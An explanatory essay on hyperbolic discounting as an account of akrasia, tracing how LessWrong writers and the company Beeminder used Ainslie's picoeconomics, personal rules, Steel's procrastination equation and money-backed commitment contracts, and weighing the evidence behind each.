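# Hyperbolic discounting as an explanation of akrasia on LessWrong and at Beeminder

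## Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting and how LessWrong connected them

Akrasia is the failure to do what one judges best and is able to do. The word is Greek, and philosophers writing in English often call it weakness of will. Someone who thinks they should get up and grade papers, and could do so, but stays on the couch watching television is acting akratically. From 2009 on, writers on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, attributed such lapses to hyperbolic discounting, a way of valuing future rewards that makes a person's preferences flip as a temptation comes near. Members also took up remedies: strict personal rules, a formula for working out why motivation is low, and, at the company Beeminder, contracts under which users forfeit money if they miss targets they set themselves.

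According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Plato's Socrates denied that anyone is ever akratic. He held that nobody who believes a better course is open to them will continue with their present one. Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper shaped the modern debate, was certain that people do act akratically. He defined a person as acting akratically in doing *b* if they do *b* intentionally, believe they could do *a* instead, and judge that, all things considered, *a* would be better. They must hold that judgment while they act. Someone who thought *a* better yesterday but thinks *b* better today has changed their mind, which philosophers do not count as akrasia.

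### How a preference flips

To discount the future is to value a reward less the longer one must wait for it. In the economists' standard model the discounting is exponential, which means that each unit of delay takes off the same proportion. If A is what a reward is worth on arrival, D the delay in days and d a daily factor below 1, the reward's value now is

V = A × d^D

Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls roughly in inverse proportion to delay:

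V = A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts.

The following example adapts one from *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics* (2009), a post in which Paul Crowley, writing as ciphergoth, explained the idea to LessWrong's readers. The numbers are invented. Staying up late to read is worth 60 to someone while they are doing it. Feeling rested is worth 100, but it comes a day later. Each cell of the table gives the value of reading, then the value of rest, as the person sees them at that time.

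| Time before the choice | Hyperbolic, k = 1 per day | Exponential, d = 0.9 | Exponential, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5.5 / 8.3 | 20.9 / 31.4 | 0.059 / 0.049 |
| 1 day | 30 / 33.3 | 54 / 81 | 30 / 25 |
| Half a day | 40 / 40 | 56.9 / 85.4 | 42.4 / 35.4 |
| At the choice | 60 / 50 | 60 / 90 | 60 / 50 |

The hyperbolic discounter prefers rest ten days ahead, is indifferent half a day before bedtime, and reads at bedtime. The patient exponential discounter always prefers rest, by the same ratio of 3 to 2, and the impatient one always prefers reading.

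The difference is that, for the hyperbolic discounter, an extra day of waiting multiplies value by (1 + D)/(2 + D), which is 11/12 when the choice is ten days off but only 1/2 when it has arrived. She is therefore about as patient as the person with a factor of 0.9 when she looks ahead, but as impatient as the person with a factor of 0.5 at bedtime.

Impatience and inconsistency are different, though people often confuse them. The impatient exponential discounter will be tired every morning, but she planned to be, so she has no reason to resolve to do otherwise. Rasmusen (2008) makes this point in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* and adds the less obvious one that inconsistency arises when the discount rate depends on distance from the present, not on the calendar date. Rasmusen might discount his eight-year-old daughter's consumption at 10% a year until 2015 and at 5%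 afterwards, because he expects her to become less impatient, and he would never have reason to revise the plan. His plans would become inconsistent only if, every year, he applied the 10% rate to the next seven years.

Economists mostly use a simpler model called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson applied to individuals in 1997. It keeps the exponential formula but multiplies the value of any reward that is not immediate by an extra factor, beta. With a daily factor of 0.9 and a beta of 0.6, rest is worth 54 at bedtime, less than reading at 60. A day earlier, beta reduces the value of both rewards, and rest is worth 48.6 to reading's 32.4. This kind of reversal is therefore not evidence that the underlying curve is a hyperbola. As Rasmusen notes, any non-exponential discounting by delay makes plans inconsistent over time.

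### From Strotz to Ainslie's pigeons

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz analyzed the problem without assuming hyperbolic discounting. He imagined a person who makes the best possible plan for consuming a fixed stock over time and is then free to reconsider it. Even if nothing unexpected happens, the person generally won't stick to the plan unless they discount all future dates at a constant rate. For example, a plan made in 1956 divides consumption between 1957 and 1958 according to the relative weight of those two years. When 1957 comes, the person will confirm the plan only if the relative weight is still the same, although both years are now closer. Only exponential discounting keeps the relative weights of all future dates fixed as they approach.

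People who fail to notice their inconsistency become what Strotz called spendthrifts. Those who notice it can choose the best plan they will actually follow, or precommit by closing off later options or arranging a penalty for their future selves. His examples of precommitment included Christmas Clubs, which were savings schemes with poor returns, and his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months, which meant giving up interest he could have used. From everyday examples rather than experiments, he supposed that most people are born overvaluing near satisfactions and learn to plan consistently through their upbringing.

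The hyperbolic curve came out of laboratory work on how animals respond to reward. Rasmusen credits it to Shin-Ho Chung and Richard Herrnstein, and to the "matching law", under which animals divide their responses among options in proportion to the reward each one yields. In a study that the psychiatrist George Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons could peck a key for a little food at once or hold off and get more food later. Earlier in the trial, they could peck another key that removed the tempting option. A minority of the birds learned to peck this second key. They left it alone when it did not remove the temptation, so they were not just pecking whatever was in front of them.

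An exponential discounter would have no use for that earlier key, because if it preferred the larger portion in advance, it would still prefer it when the time came to choose. The birds that bound themselves are therefore good evidence that preferences can change merely because time passes. They are weaker evidence that discounting is specifically hyperbolic, since quasi-hyperbolic discounting would produce the same behavior, and most of the birds never learned to bind themselves.

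Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* (2001) extends the case to people, adding human experiments and clinical observation to the animal work. Scott-Kakures's review of the book describes one of its demonstrations. Ainslie asks a room full of people to choose between a $100 cheque they can cash now and a $200 cheque they cannot cash for three years. More than half usually prefer the $100. When he delays both cheques by another six years, virtually everyone prefers the $200.

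The hyperbola fits these answers. Anyone whose k is above one third per year takes the $100 now, but nobody takes the $100 in six years' time, whatever their k. An exponential discounter who takes the first $100 would have to take the second one too. Still, the show of hands is weak evidence, because the cheques are imaginary and people answer both questions at one sitting, so nobody has changed their mind. By Rasmusen's argument, someone who discounts by calendar date, steeply for the next three years and gently for the years after the sixth, would give the same two answers and never reverse their choice.

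### What Crowley claimed

Crowley took the theory from Ainslie's book. Ainslie's approach, which he calls picoeconomics, applies the tools economists use for conflicts between people to conflicts within one person. In Crowley's account, people value distant rewards less than the lower odds of receiving them would justify, and the value falls roughly in inverse proportion to the delay. A month ahead, Crowley would rather be alert in the morning than stay up all night reading LessWrong comments. When the evening comes, the preference reverses, and Crowley is groggy again the next morning.

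Crowley compared this to knowing that on a certain day someone would force him to take a "murder pill" that would make him want nothing more than to kill as many people as possible. Rather than wait, he might frame himself for a crime now, hoping that prison would contain him later. He saw the same behaviour in an alcoholic who moves to a town where nobody sells alcohol, and he quoted Ainslie's description of "limited warfare among successive selves". He wrote that this warfare explains why people make resolutions, and why a resolution is easier to keep when it draws a line they can't cross without noticing.

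Two of Crowley's claims are stronger than his sources strictly support. He accepted that discounting in general might be rational but called the hyperbolic kind "inherently irrational", because it is inconsistent over time. Strotz had seen nothing patently irrational in a person whose preferences conflict with those of their later self, provided that they plan for the conflict, and Rasmusen points out that one can take such preferences at face value. Crowley also called hyperbolic discounting "an empirically very well confirmed result", but he cited only Ainslie's book and website for this, with no individual experiments, and researchers dispute how far it holds for humans.

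One commenter asked why evolution had not given any animal exponential discounting. Crowley guessed that hyperbolic discounting is easier to implement, and that animals in the wild face akrasia too rarely for a fix to be worthwhile. Another commenter, who worked with procrastinators, rejected hyperbolic discounting as the explanation for why students put off term papers. In this commenter's view, students come to associate the thought of writing with the pressure of the unfinished assignment, and they mistake that feeling for a dislike of the work. The delay before the reward would then have little to do with their procrastination.

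### Whether the flip is akrasia

Crowley began his post by defining akrasia as the tendency to act against one's own long-term interests. A commenter answered that this is imprudence, and that a person can be imprudent without being akratic if they wholeheartedly endorse favouring the near future. The commenter added that someone who fails to do what they judge morality demands is akratic, even if the failure doesn't harm their long-term interests.

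Crowley replied that in that case Ainslie had "somewhat turned the word to his own ends", and asked for a better one. He also defended the broader grouping, since a single theory might cover how people fall short of both morality and their own interests. The commenter suggested "inter-temporal conflict", but settled on "imprudence" after all when Crowley explained that Ainslie's subject was specifically the changes of mind that people can anticipate because of hyperbolic discounting. In LessWrong's wiki entry on akrasia, Bloom, Sotala and Nesov use the stricter definition the commenter favored, acting against one's better judgment, though many posts on the site use the looser sense.

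Professional philosophers had raised much the same difficulty, which is more than terminological. At bedtime, the late-night reader values reading at 60 and rest at 50. If those numbers express her judgment at that moment, she is doing what she judges best. She disagrees with her judgment of ten days earlier, and probably with the one she will make the next morning, but she never acts against the judgment she holds at the time. Scott-Kakures distinguishes inconsistency over time, which hyperbolic discounting produces, from inconsistency at one time, which is what many philosophers meant by akrasia. The akratic drinker reaches for the bottle while holding that something else would be better, whereas the merely impulsive one thinks "What the heck". Hanson (2008), in *Hyperbolic Discounting, Selfhood and Irrationality*, likewise argues that Ainslie's model does not yield strict akratic action,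 though it does yield a deflated version.

Once the murder pill has taken effect, the killer wholeheartedly wants to kill and acts on that want. The example shows why someone would restrict their own future choices, but it doesn't illustrate akrasia well, because akrasia involves acting against one's own judgment at the time.

Hyperbolic discounting can still allow for strict akrasia if the discount curve describes how strongly a person is motivated to pursue a reward, rather than how good they judge it to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele holds that the two can differ because a reward that seems close can motivate people out of proportion to the value they place on it when they reflect. The late-night reader could then judge at bedtime that rest is better and still be more motivated to keep reading.

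But this defence needs a separate account of her judgment, which the formula does not supply. It also means that akrasia no longer requires a preference reversal. If the impatient exponential discounter, for whom reading outweighs rest by the same ratio at every distance, also judges rest to be better, she is akratic every night even though her preferences never reverse. Unlike steady impatience, hyperbolic discounting still explains why a person sincerely plans on an early night and then reads.

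That pattern is close to what another philosopher, Richard Holton, calls weakness of will, which he distinguishes from akrasia. For Holton, people are weak-willed when they unreasonably abandon a resolution they made precisely to withstand the inclination they now feel, whether or not they still think the resolution right. Crowley's late-night reader is weak-willed in this sense if she had resolved to go to bed and not merely preferred to.

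Ainslie has an answer to the charge that he has explained the wrong thing. Scott-Kakures reports that, for Ainslie, the drinker's belief that abstaining would be better is itself a move in a bargain between present and future selves. On this view, the belief is a weak kind of personal rule, which people frame as a belief about value because a belief is more stable than a bare resolution. In the akratic's case, the move has failed. This would explain why people feel that they are acting against their better judgment. But it also makes the better judgment a tool of self-control, which philosophers will not readily accept if they think such judgments are attempts to get something right about what one has reason to do.

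## Personal rules and the procrastination equation

Ainslie's remedy for preferences that reverse over time is to make the bargain between present and future selves explicit. The person adopts a personal rule, a self-enforced resolution that makes each choice a precedent for all later choices of its kind. Someone with a rule against reading past bedtime has reason to expect that if she reads late tonight, she will do so tomorrow too, so she weighs a run of late nights against a run of early ones.

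### Why a precedent changes the sum

For the late-night reader in the earlier example, reading is worth 60 at bedtime and rest is worth 100 a day later, with k = 1 per day. Suppose she faces this choice every night and values a series of rewards by adding up their discounted values. At bedtime on the first night, she values the coming nights as follows.

| Night | Reading | Rest | Reading, total so far | Rest, total so far |
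|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Second | 30 | 33.3 | 90 | 83.3 |
| Third | 20 | 25 | 110 | 108.3 |
| Fourth | 15 | 20 | 125 | 128.3 |

Reading is still worth more to her over three nights, by 110 to 108, but over four nights rest is worth more, by 128 to 125. She prefers reading for the first night only, because only that night's reading is immediate. For every later night she already prefers rest, and over four nights those preferences outweigh the first.

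Psychologists call this grouping of choices bundling. It does nothing for an exponential discounter, whose preference doesn't depend on how far away the options are. If they prefer reading on one night, they prefer it over any number of nights. Bundling does help a quasi-hyperbolic discounter. With a daily factor of 0.9 and a beta of 0.6, bundling two nights is enough to make rest worth more than reading, by 102.6 to 92.4.

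At bedtime, however, the plan she values most is to read tonight and rest on the other three nights, which is worth 138. Ainslie (1999) concedes that grouping choices is not enough, because a person can always find something special about the present case and make it an exception. She keeps treating the four nights as a group because she believes that tonight's choice predicts the later ones.

The example shows how strong that belief must be. Reading tonight gains her 10, while resting on the other three nights is worth 13.3 more than reading. If resting tonight would make her certain to keep the rule on later nights, she will rest only if she thinks a lapse would make her at least 75% likely to lapse on each of them. Over thirty nights, resting on the later nights is worth 73 more than reading, so a likelihood of about 14% is enough. A fairly weak belief in precedent can therefore sustain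 a rule that covers many future occasions.

Bénabou and Tirole, two economists who built a formal model on Ainslie's work, found him elusive on why a lapse should make a person expect further lapses. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) argues that people remember what they did better than how tempted they were, so they judge the strength of their will from their record. In the model, if two people have the same preferences, the one with more confidence in their own willpower achieves more self-control.

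Experiments support the adding-up of future rewards more firmly than the belief that each choice sets a precedent. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, had 252 adults choose between a hypothetical $500 now and $1000 later, either as single payments or in three or nine installments. They kept the totals constant because people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Participants were willing to wait longer for the larger sum when it came in installments, and longest when there were nine. But one choice settled the whole series, so nobody could make an exception of the first payment.

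*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes two experiments that come closer to a personal rule. Some participants made a new choice each time. Others were free to do the same, but heard at the start that their first choice would usually predict their later ones. This suggestion alone made people more patient, though requiring them to make one choice for the whole series had a larger effect. Three of the four bundling experiments in the review found an improvement.

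### Bright lines and rigid rules

A precedent can deter a lapse only if the person will recognize the lapse as one. Someone who resolves to drink less whiskey can drink some now and promise to drink none later, which still counts as less, but a rule of "no alcohol" doesn't allow this. Ainslie contrasts heroin with food. A person giving up heroin has a bright line between some and none, whereas a dieter has to make judgment calls all day and may make one small exception after another until the diet is useless, without ever having clearly broken it. A bright line may therefore be worth having even if it is stricter than the person would ideally like. For example, someone might choose abstinence over one glass of wine with dinner because it is easier to police, even if the one glass might be better.

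However, Ainslie calls willpower an awkward expedient, and much of his 1999 chapter is about the damage that personal rules do. When people treat every choice as a test case, they focus on what it would prove about them and lose sight of what it is worth. They may become more cautious than their long-term interest requires because they fear they will later see a harmless indulgence as a lapse. Rules also give them a motive to misperceive their own behavior.

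A real lapse does more harm than it would without the rule, because it threatens the person's confidence in their will generally. To protect that confidence, they may decide that they can't control themselves in one particular area, such as smoking after meals or losing their temper with incompetent clerks. Ainslie calls these areas "lapse districts", after the vice districts that Victorian cities tolerated. The person stops trying to resist there, and the behavior comes to feel automatic.

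Bénabou and Tirole reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, people who are afraid of appearing weak to themselves may treat every decision as a test of their will, even when little is at stake. The authors interpret workaholism, miserliness and anorexia in this way. Such compulsion is more likely when people have little confidence in their will and can't easily tell a good excuse from a bad one, so those who most need a rule are also the most likely to end up with a harmful one.

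### Alexander's oath

Scott Alexander, who then posted on LessWrong as Yvain, tried to turn the theory into a technique and described the result in *Applied Picoeconomics* (June 2009). He wanted to go from hardly ever opening a book after school to studying for two hours a day. He wrote an oath that defined studying precisely enough to rule out watching television with a book open in his lap. He swore it ceremonially, invoking various fictional deities, and told himself that failure would doom him to a life of laziness. He took Ainslie's theory to imply that such exaggeration would help.

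He also expected that he would sometimes have to miss a day, for example if a relative was in the emergency room, and thought that breaking the oath would destroy its power. He therefore listed in advance the circumstances that would excuse him, and allowed himself five days off in the month for no reason. Because he had fixed these exemptions before any temptation arose, it was still clear what would break the oath, such as a sixth day off without an excuse. He limited the oath to one month so that he could revise it afterwards without breaking it.

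At the end of the month, Alexander reported that he had kept to the terms exactly, though his earlier resolutions to study more had ended in apathy and failure. He said the daily obligation had felt like a project deadline or having to show up for work.

The one-month limit is hard to reconcile with the bundling argument. The late-night reader prefers to keep reading whenever three or fewer nights remain, so a rule with nothing at stake beyond the month should fail in its last three days. Alexander's didn't, perhaps because his later oaths were still at stake in the last few days of studying. He warned readers that breaking one oath makes the next harder to keep.

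Alexander thought much of the theory was common sense as a metaphor but "obviously false if taken literally", and that it failed to explain how such bargaining takes place in a real mind. One commenter thought Alexander had succeeded because he had thought through the likely conflicts and decided beforehand what he would do in each, and doubted that the oath or the ritual was the cause. The commenter also thought it dangerous to tell oneself that a single failure means lifelong doom.

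Other readers' results varied. One had used the same method for years and found it extremely reliable for specific tasks lasting two weeks to three months, but used it sparingly because one failure would end their faith in it. Another resolved to do three hours of mathematics every workday, failed on the second day and had a less productive month than usual. That reader later cautioned against generalizing from this because they had undiagnosed bipolar disorder at the time.

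In the same discussion, a commenter raised a broader doubt in reply to someone whose quite different system of self-exhortation had stopped working. The commenter had been through the same cycle with prayer, meditation, daily plans, web-blocking software and written agreements with himself. Each worked perfectly for a few days, or occasionally months, and then never again. He suspected that the choice of method hardly mattered, and that the energy came from believing he had found the right one and expecting other people to admire it.

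Alexander's result fits the comment as well as it fits Ainslie, although the comment wasn't about the oath. Enthusiasm alone might sustain a new method for a month, and he was writing up his success for an audience. A record of his tenth or twelfth oath would be much better evidence. He later restated the idea in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012).

### The procrastination equation

A personal rule leaves tonight's options as attractive as they were and adds a stake in the future. Luke Muehlhauser's advice was mostly about changing how attractive the options are. In *How to Beat Procrastination* (February 2011) he summarized research on procrastination for LessWrong, drawing mainly on a book by the researcher Piers Steel. Steel's procrastination equation is

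Motivation = (expectancy × value) / (impulsiveness × delay)

Expectancy is how likely the person thinks they are to get the reward. Value includes how pleasant the task is and how rewarding its outcome is. Delay is the time until the reward arrives, and impulsiveness is how much that delay weakens the person's motivation.

Muehlhauser explained in a note that the full version has a constant in the denominator, which stops motivation from becoming infinite as the delay approaches zero. Steel, Svartdal and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Procrastination Across Multiple Goal Stages*, use a constant of 1:

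Motivation = (expectancy × value) / (1 + impulsiveness × delay)

This is the hyperbolic discounting formula, with expectancy times value in place of A and impulsiveness in place of k.

Suppose a student gives herself a 0.7 chance of success on a paper worth 100 to her. Every day she could instead choose an evening out the next day, which is worth 10 and is sure to happen. If her impulsiveness is 1 per day, her motivation for the evening out is 10/2, or 5. Her motivation for the paper is 70/(1 + D) when the deadline is D days away. This reaches 5 when D is 13, so she starts 13 days before the deadline. If her impulsiveness is 2, both motivations are weaker, but her motivation for the paper falls more because the paper is further off, and she starts only 10 days before.

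The less impulsive student will also start later than she intended. Thirty days before the deadline, she thinks about an evening out ten days away. Her motivation is only 0.9 for the evening out and 2.3 for the paper, so she plans to stay in and work. The day before the evening out, her motivation is 5 for going out and 3.2 for the paper, so she goes out.

The constant is important, although it appears in a footnote. Without it, motivation is 10 divided by impulsiveness for the evening out, and 70 divided by the product of impulsiveness and D for the paper. Impulsiveness cancels out when the two are compared, so every student starts seven days before the deadline. This short version can explain why impulsive people start later only if their impulsiveness differs between the two activities, which Muehlhauser's note allows for.

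He advised finding the term that is causing the trouble and working on that. The table combines the remedies from this post and its sequel, *My Algorithm for Beating Procrastination*.

| Problem | How to recognize it | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Low expectancy | You doubt that you can do the task, or that it will pay off | Achieve a series of small but challenging goals; spend time with people who are succeeding; picture the goal, then contrast it with where you are now |
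| Low value | The task is boring, unpleasant or frightening, or the payoff is poor | Make a dull task harder until it absorbs you; connect it to something you care about; work when you are most alert; reward yourself |
| Long delay | Most of the reward comes much later | Split the task into parts that each bring a reward |
| High impulsiveness | Other activities easily distract you | Remove temptations or arrange a penalty for failure; set specific daily goals; build routines |

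Raising the student's expectancy from 0.7 to 0.9 makes her start 17 days before the deadline instead of 13. If she arranges for the nearest evening out to always be three days away instead of one, she starts 27 days before. The numbers are invented, but they show how much can depend on how near the temptation is.

Muehlhauser's own examples are less clear-cut. He had abandoned three books because the rewards were so distant and uncertain, then published the material as separate articles, each of which brought some appreciation soon after he wrote it. He also put off studying German, which he had wanted to learn for graduate school in philosophy. When he reconsidered how likely he was to go, he decided that German wasn't worth the effort and dropped it. His low motivation in that case matched a sound judgment, so it wasn't akrasia. He admitted that he still usually procrastinated on diet and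 exercise.

### Objections to the equation

A commenter on the first post called the equation "pseudomath". Muehlhauser hadn't defined the terms or given their units, so the commenter thought a plain list of the factors that influence motivation would have been better. Muehlhauser replied that he was using the equation rhetorically. His note cited a 2006 paper by Steel and Cornelius König that gave the full version, and he added that Steel had used the equation to predict fairly accurately how students on an online course would behave. The commenter then agreed that there was real mathematics behind the formula but maintained that leaving out the constant made it wrong.

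Another reader pointed out that even without units, the equation contains more information than a list, because it multiplies expectancy by value. If multiplying them is right, no reward will motivate someone who is sure they will fail. But anyone who wants to use the equation to predict when they will start still has to decide what makes a paper worth 100 and an evening out worth 10.

P.J. Eby, another LessWrong member, made a more practical complaint. He compared the theory to telling someone that a car needs fuel, air, ignition and compression to start, which is true but of little help without the mechanism. Muehlhauser accepted this as fair. He thought the equation showed roughly where to look, and promised to discuss the details in later posts.

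One member wrote a reply post that accepted the equation as a description of people on average but objected to arranging one's life around it. The member wanted to become someone it no longer described, and was confident that such people exist. Ainslie's approach offers one way to attempt this. A personal rule motivates people because keeping or breaking it now is evidence of how they will act later, which the equation leaves out because it scores each task separately.

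### The evidence for the equation

Steel's 2007 paper *The Nature of Procrastination* combined 691 correlations from earlier research. Unpleasant tasks, delay, low confidence in one's own ability and impulsiveness all predicted procrastination strongly and consistently, as did low conscientiousness. Neuroticism and rebelliousness were only weakly connected with it. These results support the choice of terms in the equation, and Steel considered them consistent with the theory behind it. They don't show that the terms combine as the equation requires, since each could predict procrastination just as well if their effects added up.

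Steel and colleagues later followed 171 students through a 15-week psychology course with 77 assignments, nearly all self-paced. Students typically did more work as the end approached, following a hyperbolic curve that was steeper for those who said they procrastinated. On the last day, the most extreme procrastinators completed an average of over nine assignments. However, the date and self-reported procrastination together explained only 13% of the variation in daily work. Impulsiveness, as measured by questionnaire, had a correlation of just 0.14 with how late students actually worked, which is surprisingly low for a term that Muehlhauser called the biggest factor.

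More tellingly, they found that procrastinators planned to do as much work as other students but were less likely to carry out their plans, especially when the planned work was further off. Unlike steady impatience, preference reversals would produce this gap between plan and action, although over-optimism about one's future energy could too.

None of this measured how steeply the students discounted rewards. *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* (Zhang and Ma, 2024) measured it using choices between smaller amounts of money now and larger amounts later, and each participant was paid according to one of their choices. The 84 participants were New York University students who had to take part in seven hours of research during a 109-day semester, with no reward for finishing early. Those who discounted more steeply did their hours later on average, with a correlation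 of 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between students.

The correlation was 0.21 both with the day on which students finished and with their answers to a procrastination questionnaire. Neither result was statistically significant, though in a sample this small neither is clearly different from 0.28. Zhang and Ma knew of only three earlier tests. Two found no relationship, and the third found one only in tasks that rewarded people for finishing early. So steep discounting probably contributes to procrastination, but modestly. A steep exponential discounter would also tend to take the smaller, sooner payments in Zhang and Ma's task, so the correlation is better evidence that impatience matters than that the discount curve is hyperbolic.

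## Beeminder's commitment contracts and the evidence on them

Muehlhauser's remedies for procrastination included splitting tasks into parts, arranging rewards and building routines. Daniel Reeves, who created Beeminder with Bethany Soule, thinks most advice of this kind is nearly useless. He argues in *How To Do What You Want* (2010) that the later self who gives in to temptation is just as clever as the present self who makes the plans, so it sees through the lists and routines and ignores them. Reeves concludes that only a commitment device will work, meaning something a person does now to restrict or penalize their later choices.

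### Why the penalty has to be close

Reeves thinks the commitment devices people usually choose are too weak. When he polled his readers, the most popular were deleting games from their computers and signing up for a class to learn something they could have practiced alone. Someone who wants to lose twenty pounds in a year could use a stronger device, a contract to pay a friend a painful sum if they fail. But a procrastinator who signed one would ignore the goal for ten months and starve for the last two. Reeves therefore wants people to commit to steady progress and to lose the money on any day they fall behind, even if they could have caught up later.

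Under the discounting formula, a delayed fine must be much larger than an immediate one to have the same effect. At bedtime, the late-night reader from the earlier example values reading at 60 and rest at 50, so an immediate fine of anything above 10 would send her to bed. With k = 1 per day, a fine payable in ten days would have to exceed 110, and one payable in a year would have to exceed 3,660. She would also have little reason to expect to pay the distant fine, because one late night hardly affects whether she meets a goal a year away.

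Reeves makes a similar point about shame. Someone who publishes a graph of their progress is only slightly embarrassed to be slightly behind, and the embarrassment grows too gradually to stop them from falling further behind.

Reeves writes about present and future selves but calls this a rhetorical device. He believes that each person has one true self, and that immediate consequences distort that self's decisions as a drug would. Ainslie considers the bargain among successive selves real, but Reeves sees nothing to bargain over, because he thinks the person who wants out of the contract at bedtime is thinking badly. When Reeves says that no amount of discounting can account for the distortion, he presumably means exponential discounting, because he cites Ainslie's case for hyperbolic discounting as the basis of his own argument.

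### From Kibotzer to Beeminder

Reeves and Soule made the first version of Beeminder in February 2008 to help a friend track her weight. According to Beeminder's blog, they called it Kibotzer, the kibitzing robot, because it mainly sent reminders to report the day's number. Reeves introduced it to LessWrong in April 2009 with *How a pathological procrastinor can lose weight*. Users bet against the founders that they would keep their weight on a path Kibotzer drew for them. Someone who risked $1000 might win $50. Users could leave the path twice but lost the bet the third time. Reeves wrote there as if the selves were distinct, telling readers to "forget the charade that it's the same me".

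He also used contracts on himself. In November 2010 he promised $1000 to a reader if he failed to publish a new article by December 1, and another $1000 if he fell behind on his daily writing before the end of the year. He kept the money, then put up $5000 on another contract and kept that too. By then, people testing the system had risked a total of nearly $20,000.

Beeminder opened to the public on October 13, 2011. In *Anti-akrasia tool* (2011), Reeves told LessWrong's members that their enthusiasm had helped inspire him and Soule to quit their jobs and turn the project into a company. Elsewhere on LessWrong, he wrote that he didn't think Beeminder would have got off the ground without the community.

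### How a contract works

A Beeminder user chooses something to measure and reports it regularly. Beeminder plots the data on a graph with a line, which it used to call the yellow brick road and now calls the bright red line. If the data cross to the wrong side of the line, Beeminder charges the user the sum they pledged.

For a goal of studying 60 minutes a day, the graph shows the total minutes so far, and the line rises by 60 every day. A user who studies for 90 minutes today has a surplus of 30, which Beeminder calls a safety buffer, and needs to do only 30 tomorrow.

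Users can change the slope of the line whenever they like, but a change that makes the goal easier takes effect only after a week. Beeminder calls this week the akrasia horizon. In *simpler akrasia horizon* (2011), Reeves describes it as an upper bound on what counts as "immediate" when people give too much weight to immediate consequences. He assumes they can decide rationally about anything further off.

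The delay is meant to make commitment less risky. Beeminder's 2012 post on flexible self-control draws on Strotz's suggestion that people avoid binding themselves because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities. A Beeminder user can sign up to "work out more" without knowing how much exercise is realistic, then adjust the target for any time beyond the coming week. The post contrasts this with StickK, an older website for money-backed contracts, where users have to specify their commitment in advance.

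Suppose a user who has committed to 60 minutes a day decides that 30 would be enough. If she lowers the slope today, she must still do 420 minutes over the coming week, then 210 a week after that. If she has a surplus of 120 minutes, she needs to do only 300 in the first week.

Reeves thinks akratic people rarely use this option, even though it may seem to make escape too easy, because they want to take it easy just for today and always expect to do better by next week. The late-night reader is an example. When the choice is seven days off, she values rest at 11.1 and reading at 7.5, so she doesn't want to loosen next week's rule, even on a night when she would break tonight's.

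The delay doesn't stop a user with a large surplus from quitting immediately, as Reeves points out in the post *Akrasia Horizon Immunity* (April 2026). If the user in the example has a surplus of 420 minutes, she can schedule the line to go flat in a week and stop studying at once. By the time the surplus runs out, the line is flat and she no longer has to study. Beeminder presents this as a reward for working ahead, and says that anyone disciplined enough to maintain such a surplus wouldn't need the service.

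That is not quite right, because a burst of enthusiasm could produce the surplus without any lasting discipline. Seven extra hours over one weekend would let her abandon the goal on impulse without being charged, though she would still have done all the work she owed for the week. Reeves had suggested a partial fix in 2011, making the line steeper so that it uses up the surplus, but the user has to choose to do this.

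### Where the one-week figure comes from

Reeves acknowledged that he had little evidence for choosing a week. In *Anti-akrasia tool* he based the choice on a study of grocery shopping and "raw guesswork". Beeminder's September 2011 post on the horizon referred to "thus-far scant evidence". By March 2012 the company also cited its own accumulating evidence, but gave no figures.

Reeves says that people who order groceries online for delivery tomorrow buy a lot more ice cream and a lot fewer vegetables than when they order for next week. The study behind this claim, *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2010), covers over a million orders that customers of a North American grocer placed in 2005, between one and five days before delivery. The researchers paid 154 people to rate types of grocery on how much people want them and how much people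 should have them. They then compared different orders by the same customer.

Customers who ordered further ahead bought slightly more virtuously. The table shows the change for each extra day, for orders placed two to five days ahead. The average order was $155.

| Type of grocery | Change in share of spending, in percentage points | Change in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | +0.24 | +0.37 |
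| Ten types with the highest "should" ratings relative to "want" | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Ten types with the lowest | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Treats | −0.04 | −0.07 |

Customers spent about 20 cents less per order on treats when they ordered five days ahead rather than two. Next-day orders, which made up three quarters of the total, didn't fit the trend, since they contained about the same proportions of "want" and "should" groceries as orders placed two days ahead. A follow-up survey suggested that people shopping for tomorrow have particular meals in mind, which might make them choose healthier food.

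The study can't support a one-week horizon, because it includes no orders for the following week and doesn't show the effect stopping at any particular delay. Milkman and colleagues also didn't assign delivery times at random, and they acknowledge that whatever leads people to plan ahead may also lead them to eat better.

If people really discount hyperbolically, Beeminder's one-week delay will also be longer than necessary for some goals and much too short for others. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a delay only has to be longer than whatever counts as immediate. Hyperbolic discounting has no such boundary, and when a preference flips depends on the rewards. The late-night reader's preference flips half a day before bedtime. If the benefit worth 100 came thirty days after the choice instead of one, as the benefits of exercise might, her preference would flip 44 days before. She would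 already want to loosen the rule a week ahead, and Beeminder would let her.

### Trials of commitment contracts

Users' success rates are poor evidence that contracts work, because people who risk their own money may already be unusually determined. Beeminder made this complaint in a 2015 post on a smoking trial, about competitors who boasted that 80% of their users succeeded, and added that some of those users may have lied to keep their money. The trial's researchers, who published it that year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, addressed both problems by assigning smokers to groups at random, counting everyone in each group whether or not they accepted the offer, and using saliva and urine tests to check who had quit.

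Of the smokers who received only standard treatment, 6% quit, compared with 16% of those offered $800 for quitting. Other smokers were offered a contract under which they would deposit $150 of their own money, lose it if they failed, and get it back with another $650 if they quit. Only 14% accepted, but 52% of those who accepted quit, which brought the quit rate for everyone offered the contract to 10%.

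These figures allow a rough estimate of how much was due to self-selection. If the offer made no difference to the people who refused it, the increase of 4 percentage points in the overall quit rate came entirely from the 14% who accepted. Their quit rate must then have risen by about 29 points, from about 23% to 52%. They were much more likely than other smokers to quit even without the contract, but it still roughly doubled their chances. However, the contract included a $650 reward, and Beeminder pays its users nothing for succeeding.

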